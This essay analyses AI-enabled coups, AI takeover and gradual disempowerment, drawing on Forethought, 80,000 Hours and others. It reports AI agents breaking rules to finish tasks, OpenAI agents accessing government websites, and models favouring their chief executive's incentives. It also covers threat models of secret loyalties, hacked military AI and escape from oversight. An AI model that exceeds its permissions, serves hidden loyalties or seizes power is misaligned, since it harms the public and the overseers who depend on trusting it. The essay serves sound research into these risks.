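Anyone who wanted to seize a country has so far needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces can also stand aside and let a government fall.

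A ruler who needs many people's help also needs their consent, and AI that can do their jobs weakens this check. 80,000 Hours uses the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, to show why leaders of large undertakings have had to convince a big workforce that the plan is good, or at least acceptable. An AI workforce may not need convincing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator whose army and police consist of completely loyal drones and robots that suppress any uprising.

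Human refusal was never a dependable protection, since plenty of soldiers have carried out massacres when ordered to. It works mainly because a plotter can't know in advance who will refuse, and asking around may expose him. An army that runs on copies of one AI model removes much of that uncertainty by letting him test one copy in private to learn roughly how all of them will respond. But if that copy refuses, the rest probably will too, and he can't use promises to win over just some of them. Automation could therefore make a coup much easier or much harder, depending on whom the AI obeys.

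Armies may automate even if nobody is plotting to take control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will replace human operators because AI is faster and possibly cheaper, and because forgoing better weapons looks irresponsible when rivals adopt them. It reasonably concludes that each country should want its enemies to keep humans in charge of their weapons, since humans can show compassion and disobey orders. Citizens have the same reason to want humans in their own army.

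### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues (2025) identify three risk factors for AI-enabled coups: AI that is loyal to an institution's leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Military AI could be made loyal to a leader even if nobody is planning a coup at the time. A defence ministry might train its systems to obey the head of state and neglect to limit this to lawful orders. Years later, whoever holds that office could use the systems to stage a coup.

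AI may also favour its boss without any such training. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money at once and paid off later. The models tended to recommend what served the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. Considerations such as how close the company was to its earnings target did not explain the result. A model that protects its boss's bonus might still refuse to help him break the law, let alone stage a coup. But the experiment suggests that models can be loyal to the person in charge by default, and that making them loyal to the institution may take deliberate work.

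Some developers are doing that work. Anthropic uses its constitution for its model Claude to instruct it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, calls this encouragement of conscientious objection the document's most striking feature. If this worked, it would give an automated army a check similar to human soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

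This protection has several gaps. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, but Anthropic also has models for specialised uses that don't fully fit it, and an army would be likely to buy that kind. An article in Lawfare objects to the name because a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do. This matters in practice because the company that writes the rule can also rewrite it. Training may also work less well for some users or languages than for others. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much models help users who want to shift power, checks whether the help depends on who asks and in which language. It cites earlier work by Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that eight models, some from American developers, favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian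 ones when prompted in Mandarin.

Even an AI that strictly obeys the law might not stop a patient ruler. According to research that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on, elected leaders who dismantle democracy today more often expand their own powers step by step than stage a classic coup. Each step may be legal, or at least arguable until a court rules on it. An AI that waits for the ruling before helping would offer some protection, but a leader who has already replaced the judges can get the ruling he wants.

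Secret loyalties are more useful to a plotter who has no official authority over the systems. AI with a hidden allegiance behaves normally until the plotter needs it. The plotter could be a company executive, but 80,000 Hours also mentions foreign governments and factions within the army or the state. Someone has to train the allegiance into the AI, and every engineer who works on the training is a possible witness. As AI takes over more of the engineering, there are fewer possible witnesses. A plotter might also skip training and hack military systems once they are in service. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that this would appeal to an enemy because a successful cyberattack on an automated army gives the attacker control of its weapons, while bombing only destroys them.

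Exclusive access makes the other two problems worse. If one company has much stronger AI than anyone else, outside auditors have to look for hidden loyalties using weaker tools than those available to the people who may have planted them. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models internally without releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that power could build up this way without anyone outside noticing, until a small group has AI that surpasses the best human experts at political persuasion, military command and hacking. It adds that a company could gain power over a government unintentionally if the government came to depend on the company's AI for critical operations.

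Rulers and constitutions have long guarded against coups by dividing armed force among rival services. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of computers helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Suppose a country could defeat a coup with loyal air force drones, a court order that shuts down the plotters' data centres, or a second company's AI that exposes the plot. If all three rely on the same cloud provider, whoever controls that provider can disable them together. Mathematicians call a set that includes at least one element of every route a hitting set, and the practical task is to make sure that no small group controls one.

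### How the plot compares with an AI takeover

The forum post *AI-enabled coups* calls such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. Its comparison has three steps. If the middle step is split into control of the AI and the wish for power, the resulting four steps match the four premises of the power-seeking argument.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
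| Capability | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| Control | The AI is misaligned | A small group controls the AI |
| Motive | The AI seeks power to reach its goals | The people in the group seek power |
| Seizure | The AI takes power for itself | The AI takes power for the group |

It is much easier to accept that people will seek power than that AI will. People have attempted coups throughout recorded history, whereas the claim about AI is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. A human plotter may also start with an advantage, since a president or a general already has an office, a budget and subordinates who are used to obeying him. An AI trying to take over would have to obtain these or do without them while its developers were watching it.

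Controlling the AI is the harder step for plotters. They have to get it to work for them alone and not for others with a claim on it, such as the legislature that paid for it. They also have to start from a position that few people hold, since only a handful of companies and states lead in AI. Most of the people who run those companies and states will presumably never attempt a takeover.

The capability step is less demanding than it looks in the table. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country without any technological advantage by persuading the other forces not to intervene. Someone who controls even a small automated force and an AI that is good at persuasion might not need superhuman AI. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and backsliding all the way to dictatorship is rare there. This is partly because people expect an attempt to fail and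 don't join it, though a plotter with an AI workforce would have less need for them to join.

Someone who took over one country would still not control humanity's future. *AI-enabled coups* argues that the best strategy for someone who wanted to control the whole world might be to take the United States first, or whichever country led in AI, and then expand. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, and says there might be a long path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions. Other countries have nuclear weapons and would have strong reasons to resist. How far a lead in AI could overcome their resistance depends mostly on its size.

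### How a lead of months becomes a large gap

The leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that they may not stay this close. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months would become a much larger lead in ability.

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every six months. A company three months ahead of its rival is then about 1.4 times as capable. If an intelligence explosion makes the leader's progress ten times faster, its ability doubles five times in three months, making it 32 times as capable as its rival, even though the rival hasn't slowed down. The rival may start its own explosion three months after the leader, but for a while nobody can match the leader.

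Cotra expects societies to need AI for protection against AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Defenders already use AI to find and patch flaws in software. If one company's AI were far ahead, nobody else's would be good enough for defence, and the police and the army would have to rely on the company they might need protection from. The company could sell them AI that was loyal to its chief executive, which Cotra compares to a government run entirely by foreign double agents. Or it could sell nothing and use its best AI internally to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

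This argument depends on the speed of the explosion, as Cotra says repeatedly. Research may hit diminishing returns, or require experiments that take months however clever the researchers are. If so, those who are behind will catch up. 80,000 Hours adds that progress may start to depend less on expensive training runs and more on letting models think for longer, which more companies could afford.

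A company with a three-month lead in AI has about three months to turn it into power. Factories take longer than that to build, so a secret robot army looks implausible unless AI also learns to build things very fast. But hacking an existing automated army could take only days. The danger of a short lead therefore depends a good deal on how much of the army, the police and the civil service has already moved to AI when the lead appears. Slow adoption by these institutions would reduce this danger, though it is a drawback in most other respects.

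Cotra suggests two rules for AI companies. They would have to offer for sale any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. An outside party would have to verify that companies follow both rules. Cotra also considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this is hard to engineer and leaves them less time for safety work.

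The rule about sales would formally end exclusive access, but buying a model doesn't give a customer the chips to run a million copies of it. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. The rule about training seems more valuable against a coup, because it would still work while one company was far ahead. It is also harder to verify, for the same reason that secret loyalties are hard to find.

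### Why heads of government worry forecasters more

Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, expected that the government would first partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, and that the executive branch would decide in detail what values their AI had. That would prevent a company from holding the power of a state, but it would give that power to the people who run the government.

Estimates that nonplus published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 support this worry. The estimated chance of control by fewer than 25 people is 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. Most of that 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts alone add up to only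 about 8%.

nonplus's reason for the low figure is that a company would first have to overcome its own government, whose officials can notice its growing strength and are able to block it. This also helps to explain why the two largest routes are so large. An autocrat doesn't need a coup, because he already controls the state and only needs his country to win the race. A president who works with a company brings it the army and the legal authority that would otherwise stand in its way, and gets an AI workforce in return. Each partner removes the other's main obstacle.

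The numbers deserve only modest trust. nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The order of the routes is probably more reliable than their estimated probabilities, but it also depends on how well governments would react. To use invented figures, if a company leader had a 40% chance of making a serious attempt and the government failed to stop one attempt in five, the leader would have an 8% chance of taking control. If the government failed to stop two in five, the chance would be 16%.

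Recent events give some reason to doubt governments' oversight of AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission months before. A government that learns about intrusions into its own websites from the company responsible may also fail to see a coup coming.

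But a government that chooses not to regulate a company can still send the police to its offices, and it has much stronger reasons to do so if the company threatens the government's power. The Department of War used a milder kind of force in its dispute with Anthropic when it put a supply-chain designation on the company, which a federal court ruled unlawful retaliation in August 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The case is mildly reassuring about both dangers, since the state could put pressure on an AI company and a court could restrain the state. But neither check would help much against a plot nobody had noticed. The 8% figure is therefore most open to doubt in the case that worries Cotra, where a company gets far ahead in a few months and keeps its strongest AI to itself.

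*AGI and World Government*, an earlier work from the same research group, Forethought, leaned the other way. It argued tentatively that a government should lead the first project to build AI as capable as people, because corporate governance wasn't designed to control political power. A private developer's AI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and the chief executive might outwit or collude with the board. This is a good argument against leaving the project to companies. But if heads of government account for most of the risk, it doesn't favour a government project unless the legislature and the courts also have real control over it.

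### Gaining control through wealth and lobbying

Some people who worry about concentrated power don't expect a coup. In an interview that Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Rose Hadshar described a United States in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. In her scenario, people are getting richer and go along with it, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else reads and believes.

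AI could bring this about by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, especially those who own the best AI. In the extreme case, a company or country outgrows the rest of the world. A company that started with 1% of world output and doubled in size every year, while everyone else grew by 3% a year, would produce half of the world's output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. No company earns even 1% of world output today. To keep doubling, it would need to keep its monopoly, stop its suppliers and customers from growing rich along with it, and persuade its government not to tax it or break it up. 80,000 Hours thinks this could happen only with a very concerted effort.

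Lobbying needs much less money. An AI company could study every member of Congress, make each a personal case for the policy it wanted, and offer them money and superhuman help in the next campaign. Nobody knows how well this would work, because people may already be about as good at resisting persuasion as they need to be. If officials and voters come to rely on AI to understand a fast-changing world, the companies that build it could also sway their judgement less visibly by biasing the advice it gives, perhaps without intending to. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes how this might look inside a government, where officials would still sign the decisions but could choose only from options determined by AI.

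*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap AI strengthens citizens against politicians. Checking a politician's claim against the evidence, or against what they said three years ago, now takes time and expertise, but an AI agent could do it for anyone. This would make it harder to rule from behind the scenes, if citizens can get advice from AI whose makers have no stake in the answer. That seems achievable in a market with many suppliers, but not in one with only one or two.

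Anthropic is an example of how a few people can already control an important AI company whose shares are publicly traded. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the company's main classes of stock separate voting power from financial stake.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
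|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' single share also carries the power to elect every director whom the trust doesn't choose, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's shares, which is mainly when the public has a say. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's power has no expiry date. At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman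 Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat.

Eleven people therefore hold formal control, well below the limit of 25 in nonplus's definition. But they control only one company, and the arrangement is not that unusual. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. The trust also divides the power, since directors it chose form a majority of the board. Giving public shareholders a normal vote might be worse for safety if they pressed for profit.

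Outsiders can't easily judge whether the trust would restrain a founder. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which described the arrangements just before the filing, noted that the agreement governing the trust isn't public. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. If the board split evenly, for instance because a seat was empty, the chief executive could break the tie. A board also controls AI only indirectly, because it meets occasionally while staff train and run the models every day. A chief executive with AI secretly loyal to him could take control without changing any of the votes in the table.

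Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but they won't lose the controlling vote by doing so, because their wealth and their votes are now largely separate. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that at the close of the first day's trading, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, slightly more than the combined net worth of the poorest 45 million American families. That comparison mostly reflects how little those families own after subtracting their debts. Each founder held roughly 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $23 billion at that day's closing price. A fraction of the $433 billion would pay for an enormous amount of lobbying, and 5,300 people with similar interests may use their money in similar ways without any of them planning to rule.

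### Whether the AI would obey the plotter

All the deliberate routes assume that AI does what the plotters want. It may turn on them instead, and 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of this could discourage people from trying. This risk lowers the overall chance of human takeover, but not nonplus's 23% estimate, which already assumes that alignment works. It also matters less for the gradual route, because an oligarch who lives on dividends doesn't have to trust an AI to help with a conspiracy.

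A plotter who wants to use AI in a coup needs it to obey them over the law, so general obedience isn't enough. Good alignment can produce AI that does this or AI that puts the law first. If the public versions refuse to help with a coup, the plotter can look for versions that don't. AI companies keep some models for research without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Strict limits on who can use those models would remove an easy way to get help with a coup, with little inconvenience to anyone else.

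A plotter also has to worry that someone else has built a secret loyalty into the AI he uses. A general who buys his drones from an AI company can't easily tell whether they will obey him during a coup, report him to the president or wait for orders from the company's chief executive. The chief executive has the same problem if foreign spies or his own engineers have tampered with the training. As long as nobody can check whom an AI serves, anyone who uses one to try to seize power takes a serious risk. Better audits would make hidden loyalties easier to detect for an honest government, and also for any plotter who got hold of the audit tools.

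## Whether rule by a few people would be worse than rule by AI

If somebody uses AI to seize the world, either that person or the AI ends up in charge. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note written for Forethought in January 2025 and updated that May, Tom Davidson leans toward thinking that the person would be worse. He compares how much harm each would do after taking over, not how likely each takeover is.

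### Why Davidson fears a human ruler more

Davidson thinks today's AI models live up to human moral standards better than humans do because the two were rewarded for different behaviour. Evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still profit from subtler selfishness throughout their lives. Developers reward AI for appearing kind and helpful. They can also watch its behaviour, and to some extent its thoughts, far more closely than any society watches its members. Developers will make mistakes, but unlike evolution, they are trying to reward good behaviour.

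Davidson also expects the people who seize power to be worse than most, because they are likely to be self-obsessed and to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Some people want others to suffer, out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien goals might kill people who were in its way, but it would have no old enemies to torment. It would also need to be extremely competent to seize power, so it would probably avoid disastrous mistakes such as mishandling a rival's threats. Davidson gives this argument about competence a lot of weight, though he concedes that a human who took an AI's advice could do just as well.

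Davidson points out that the weakest part of the argument is the step from today's models to future ones. Developers are running out of internet text, so more of the training may consist of tasks that a computer sets and marks. Such training rewards success more than kindness. It might produce AI that wants to make progress every minute, avoids anything the task doesn't require and hates running out of time. These traits are useful in a software engineer, but an AI that ruled by them might spend most of the universe's resources on something worthless to us. Davidson still expects such AI to keep some kindness from the rest of its training and to create a good deal of value. An AI counsellor would probably keep more of that kindness than an AI that runs warehouses. He suggests training AI software engineers in simulated companies and sometimes grading how they treat colleagues and customers.

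In 2026, some agents broke rules to finish ordinary tasks, much as this worry predicts. Their behavior doesn't show what such an agent would do if it controlled the world, but it weakens the assumption that the AI most likely to take over will be as considerate as a chatbot.

### What seizing power reveals about the ruler

Even if AI is better than people on average, the AI that seizes power might be worse than the people who would. In an example with invented numbers, every human and every possible AI has a score for moral quality. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores follow one with a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows what values future AI will have. If anyone who scores below −1 seizes power given the chance, 16% of people and 25% of AIs would do so. Those people average about −1.5 and those AIs about −2.8,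 because the wider spread puts more AIs far below −1 despite their higher average.

Davidson then corrects this model, arguing that power helps with good goals as well as bad ones, so good values alone don't stop someone from taking it. The main restraint is a willingness to defer to others, which includes respect for law, property and freedom. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to instil deference, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to instil kindness, since deference may be harder to teach.

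The model can include this as r, the correlation between willingness to defer and moral quality. If the least deferential 16% of people and 25% of AIs seize power, the average human ruler scores −1.5r and the average AI ruler scores 1 − 3.8r. The results are the same as before if r is 1, but the average AI ruler is better if r is below about 0.44.

| Assumption | Average human ruler | Average AI ruler |
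|---|---|---|
| Everyone below −1 seizes power | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| The same, but AI scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| The same as the first row, but only people below −2.5 seize power | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Deference decides, r = 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Deference decides, r = 0 | 0 | 1 |

Davidson also doubts that AI values will vary so widely. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI pick up, so an AI will probably care about things people can recognise. One objection is that moral concepts shift as knowledge grows. People a thousand years ago, for example, might have said that only God was good. Davidson replies that human values would go on shifting too. But the second row of the table shows how much his argument depends on AI values not varying widely. If moral quality decides who seizes power, AI values need to vary only slightly more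 than human values for the AI ruler and the human ruler to be equally good.

His point about deference supports his case more strongly, especially if kindness and deference are more closely correlated in people than in AI. That seems likely, because people who violate others' rights usually care little about those people's welfare too, whereas developers might teach an AI kindness and deference by separate methods and fail at only one.

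The model's deeper fault is that it puts strange values and cruel values on a single scale, as if they were bad in the same way. An AI that covered the galaxy with identical machines would leave it about as valuable as an empty one, whereas a sadist with the same power could make it worse than that.

### What AI rule would do to people

The most obvious reason to fear rule by AI more than rule by a few people is the risk of extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people now living, on average, and have a 25% chance of killing everyone. Most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. AI that expanded its factories as fast as possible could boil the oceans or break up the biosphere for materials, killing people as a side effect.

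Greenblatt gives extinction a lower chance than he otherwise would because sparing people would take so little from the AI. It would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough. The AI might have that preference itself, or might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing us. But a slight preference wouldn't restrain an AI in a great hurry, or several AIs in a race where none would risk slowing down. It also wouldn't protect people during the takeover, when killing them might help the AI to win.

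One commenter put the chance that such an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, arguing that if developers had come that close to giving it human values, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is the selection effect again, and how much it matters depends on how easily an AI could have kindness without deference. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and the AI would either lose early or have to wipe them out. His expected death toll after a takeover is about 89% of humanity. Both sets of figures are guesses, but even the lower one means some four billion deaths.

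Bales distinguishes three ways survivors could lose power. Domination is illegitimate power over people, incapacitation is the loss of their ability to build good lives, and disenfranchisement is the loss of their influence over where civilisation goes. An AI can become far more capable without causing any of these, just as a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and powerful while patients also gain. An AI would have reason to dominate people only if it were strong enough to coerce them but still weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone and doubts that it necessarily exists. Even within it, trade might take fewer resources than force and be safer for the AI.

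An AI beyond that zone might not want to rule people, but it could still take the land and energy they live on. It would need few resources if its goals were modest, but might leave us nothing if they had no limit in space or time. Bales also describes a milder outcome, in which people keep a flourishing Earth while AI builds a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would then have no say over most of the galaxy, but might hardly notice this in daily life.

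A human ruler would probably be more interested in people than an AI would. He may want admirers, friends, or rivals to humiliate, which makes extinction less likely but domination more likely. His conquest could still kill a great many people if countries with nuclear weapons resisted it. Davidson adds that some people might not care about human extinction as such.

### Whether a human ruler would soften

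Some optimists think human rule would turn out well even if the ruler started out selfish. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that the struggle for power corrupted past rulers, and that truly secure power would improve most people. Every earlier ruler could lose his throne, and often his life. Rulers did much of their harm as a means to something else, as when Leopold II brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Other harm came from bad information. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear and could get the truth by asking. He could also make everyone else rich without noticing the cost. The essay gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good results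 in the long run, and a 1–10% chance of truly horrible ones.

A human ruler might well be generous, because generosity would take so little of his wealth. Most people give strangers something, though rarely much, and a tiny share of a galaxy's resources would be enough to end poverty on Earth. But a ruler who no longer needed his subjects' work or loyalty would lose a reason to treat them well, along with his motives for cruelty, so how he treated them would depend on what he wanted for its own sake.

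*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* applies the same hope to a living autocrat. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, here means what he would want after ideal reflection. The essay argues that autocrats reach the top mostly through competence and do many of their worst deeds to stay there. They have friends and a sense of beauty like anyone else, so their considered wishes should be far better than inhuman values or an empty universe. Even a ruler who wanted to torture his enemies forever could do it on one planet and let the rest of the universe flourish, and he would have to create vast numbers of new victims to outweigh that good.

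A commenter pointed out a flaw in this last step, which is that a selfish ruler's kindness may be as limited as his cruelty. Rather than fill the universe with happy people, he might save its resources to prolong his own life, keeping a small court that lived and died at his whim. The suffering and the happiness would then be on about the same scale. The commenter also thought that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that victory by such a person would be worse than extinction.

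Nobody knows how common such people are. One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to the Putin essay, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once nothing threatens them, but put the risk for a world ruler at about 10%, since psychopaths seek power. Others argued over whether the climb to power favours cruelty. It often requires hurting people, but that doesn't mean it favours those who enjoy it, just as baseball requires running but doesn't especially reward a love of running. The first commenter also looked at hereditary rulers who lived under little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled fairly well, while the others had served the nobles around them and ignored everyone else. That informal count is some of the little historical evidence anyone offers, and it is much less encouraging than 90–99%.

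A ruler also will not necessarily do what he would want after ideal reflection, and nobody could make him reflect. The optimists expect him to ask his AI whether his critics are right. They doubt that he would order it to flatter him, because he would remember giving the order, but people often knowingly choose agreeable company.

### Whether a regime could last for ever

People living under a dictator have always been able to hope that he would die. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how advanced technology could take that hope away. A world government could write a constitution, build an AI whose goal was to enforce it, and put the police and army under that AI. The government could store copies of the AI in many places in case one was destroyed. As the working versions learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still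 had the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the American constitution means.

The ruler might not die either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A ruler who preferred to leave successors could design their values. He could also design his subjects to approve of him, so he wouldn't need to spy on them. If he ruled everywhere, no foreign rival could overthrow him, and once scientists had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would upset his plans.

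None of this has to exist on the day he takes power. If he can hold on for ten years, he can use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the forty after that. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means the point of no return could come long before anyone could build a permanent regime.

Suppose a dictatorship has a 1% chance each year of ending or turning benign. If that chance stays the same, half of such regimes will have ended or turned benign within 69 years, and almost all will eventually. If the rulers make themselves completely secure after 30 years, only 26% of the regimes ever do either. The argument that human rule is easier to recover from than AI rule therefore applies mainly to the years before the ruler is secure.

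A dictator with permanent power could still change his values. MacAskill says he might later give up power or think hard about his beliefs, and would have plenty of time to do so if he lived for ever. But he would never have to hear an opposing view or justify himself to anyone, and MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on that kind of pressure. One commenter thought few people would fix their values for ever, because they would lose the freedom to change their minds. Another answered that religious believers might do it to protect their faith. A ruler who worried that an enemy might manipulate him could also tell his AI to refuse any future order to surrender power, and then he couldn't undo the regime even if he changed his mind.

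An AI regime would have most of these advantages from the start, since software doesn't age and can copy itself exactly. So lock-in removes much of what made human rule look better than AI rule, but it doesn't make human rule the worse of the two.

### What a larger ruling group adds and costs

A human takeover could leave one person in charge or several thousand. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that, if the only goal is to reach a nearly ideal future, between 10,000 and a million people should hold power, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. This reasoning matters most if the best futures are hard to reach. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* builds on the view that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value.

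In the main model, most powerful people are "easygoers" who want a pleasant life in our galaxy and care little about distant ones. A few are "bodhisattvas", who have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same distant galaxies for an incompatible purpose. If an auction distributes the galaxies, the easygoers bid for the nearby ones and the other two groups share the rest. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B / (B + R) of its possible value. Putting more people in power raises the chance of including at least one bodhisattva, but also the chance of including a "destroyer", who might, for example, set off a physical process that ruins the universe.

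Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, that rivals are equally common, and that one person in a million is a destroyer.

| People in power | Expected share of possible value, ignoring destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

On these figures, a junta of 25 is almost as bad as a single dictator, and 10,000 rulers are far better than either. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, so the last column deserves less weight. The rate of bodhisattvas matters far more, and the essay's estimates of it range from one person in four to one in a million. If it is one in four, even a single dictator has a decent chance of doing nearly the best thing, much as the optimists about secure power expect.

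A larger group can also agree to fund what Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls moral public goods, while a dictator has nobody to make such an agreement with. Moral public goods are things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but that each person wants less than some private project. If I value a dollar spent on such a good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on myself, I won't pay for it alone. But if a thousand people like me each agree to give a dollar, I get back as much value as I gave, and with more than a thousand, everyone gains.

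Argument among equals also improves people's values, and most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of rulers from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. But people who plot to seize power together are likely to be colleagues or old allies, who differ much less than strangers do, so 25 of them might be only as morally diverse as three or four strangers. An AI takeover could be less diverse still. A million copies of one model might share a single set of values, though a coalition of models from rival developers might have several.

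### How the far future changes the answer

For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, human takeover looks clearly less bad than AI takeover. Greenblatt's estimates imply billions of deaths under AI, and a human ruler would have to be exceptionally murderous, or start an enormous war, to kill as many.

Davidson mostly asks how well the winner would use the universe's resources. By that measure, human extinction matters less than it seems. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our region. After a takeover, AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who says this would be bad in the long run has to claim that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill expects most readers to agree, but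 points out that they then can't refuse to compare one human-run future with another.

The comparison depends largely on whether twice the resources could produce twice the value. If they could, Earth is a negligible part of what is at stake, and Bales's galaxy of AI with a happy human reserve could achieve great value or lose nearly all of it, depending on what the AI built. If a flourishing Earth provides most of the value anyone could want, a human or AI ruler who left it alone would do little harm, and the chance of extinction becomes the main reason to fear rule by AI more than rule by a few people.

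People also disagree about how much suffering counts. Suppose AI takeover would leave the future worth 20% of its best possible value, while a human ruler would have a 90% chance of softening and achieving 50%, and a 10% chance of turning out to be a sadist. Human rule is then better on average unless the sadist's universe is more than two and a half times as bad as the best one is good. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering will accept that it could be that bad, and will fear the human more. The result depends just as much on how far the ordinary ruler softens. If he achieves only 25%, AI rule is better on average as long as the sadist's universe is more than a quarter as bad as the best one is good.

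## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing power

Unlike a coup or an AI takeover, gradual disempowerment doesn't require any person or AI to seek power. Jan Kulveit summarizes the argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Economies, states and cultures suit people as well as they do mostly because people are extremely useful to them. When human thinking stops being useful, these systems are likely to drift away from what people want, and people will lose control of them.

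The longer argument has four premises. First, institutions serve people partly because they need people. Second, AI removes that need. Third, anyone who still keeps people involved is at a competitive disadvantage. Fourth, losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another until nobody can undo them. Someone who accepts only the first two premises should expect most people to lose power, though the owners of the AI may do very well.

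### Why institutions serve people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper that named the danger, distinguishes two kinds of influence. People have explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence because institutions rely on them to do the work. A factory that needs skilled staff has to pay them, and a ministry that needs clerks can do only what its clerks will put up with.

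David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, applied this to politics in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and argued that democracy spread more through competition than through moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and richer economies.

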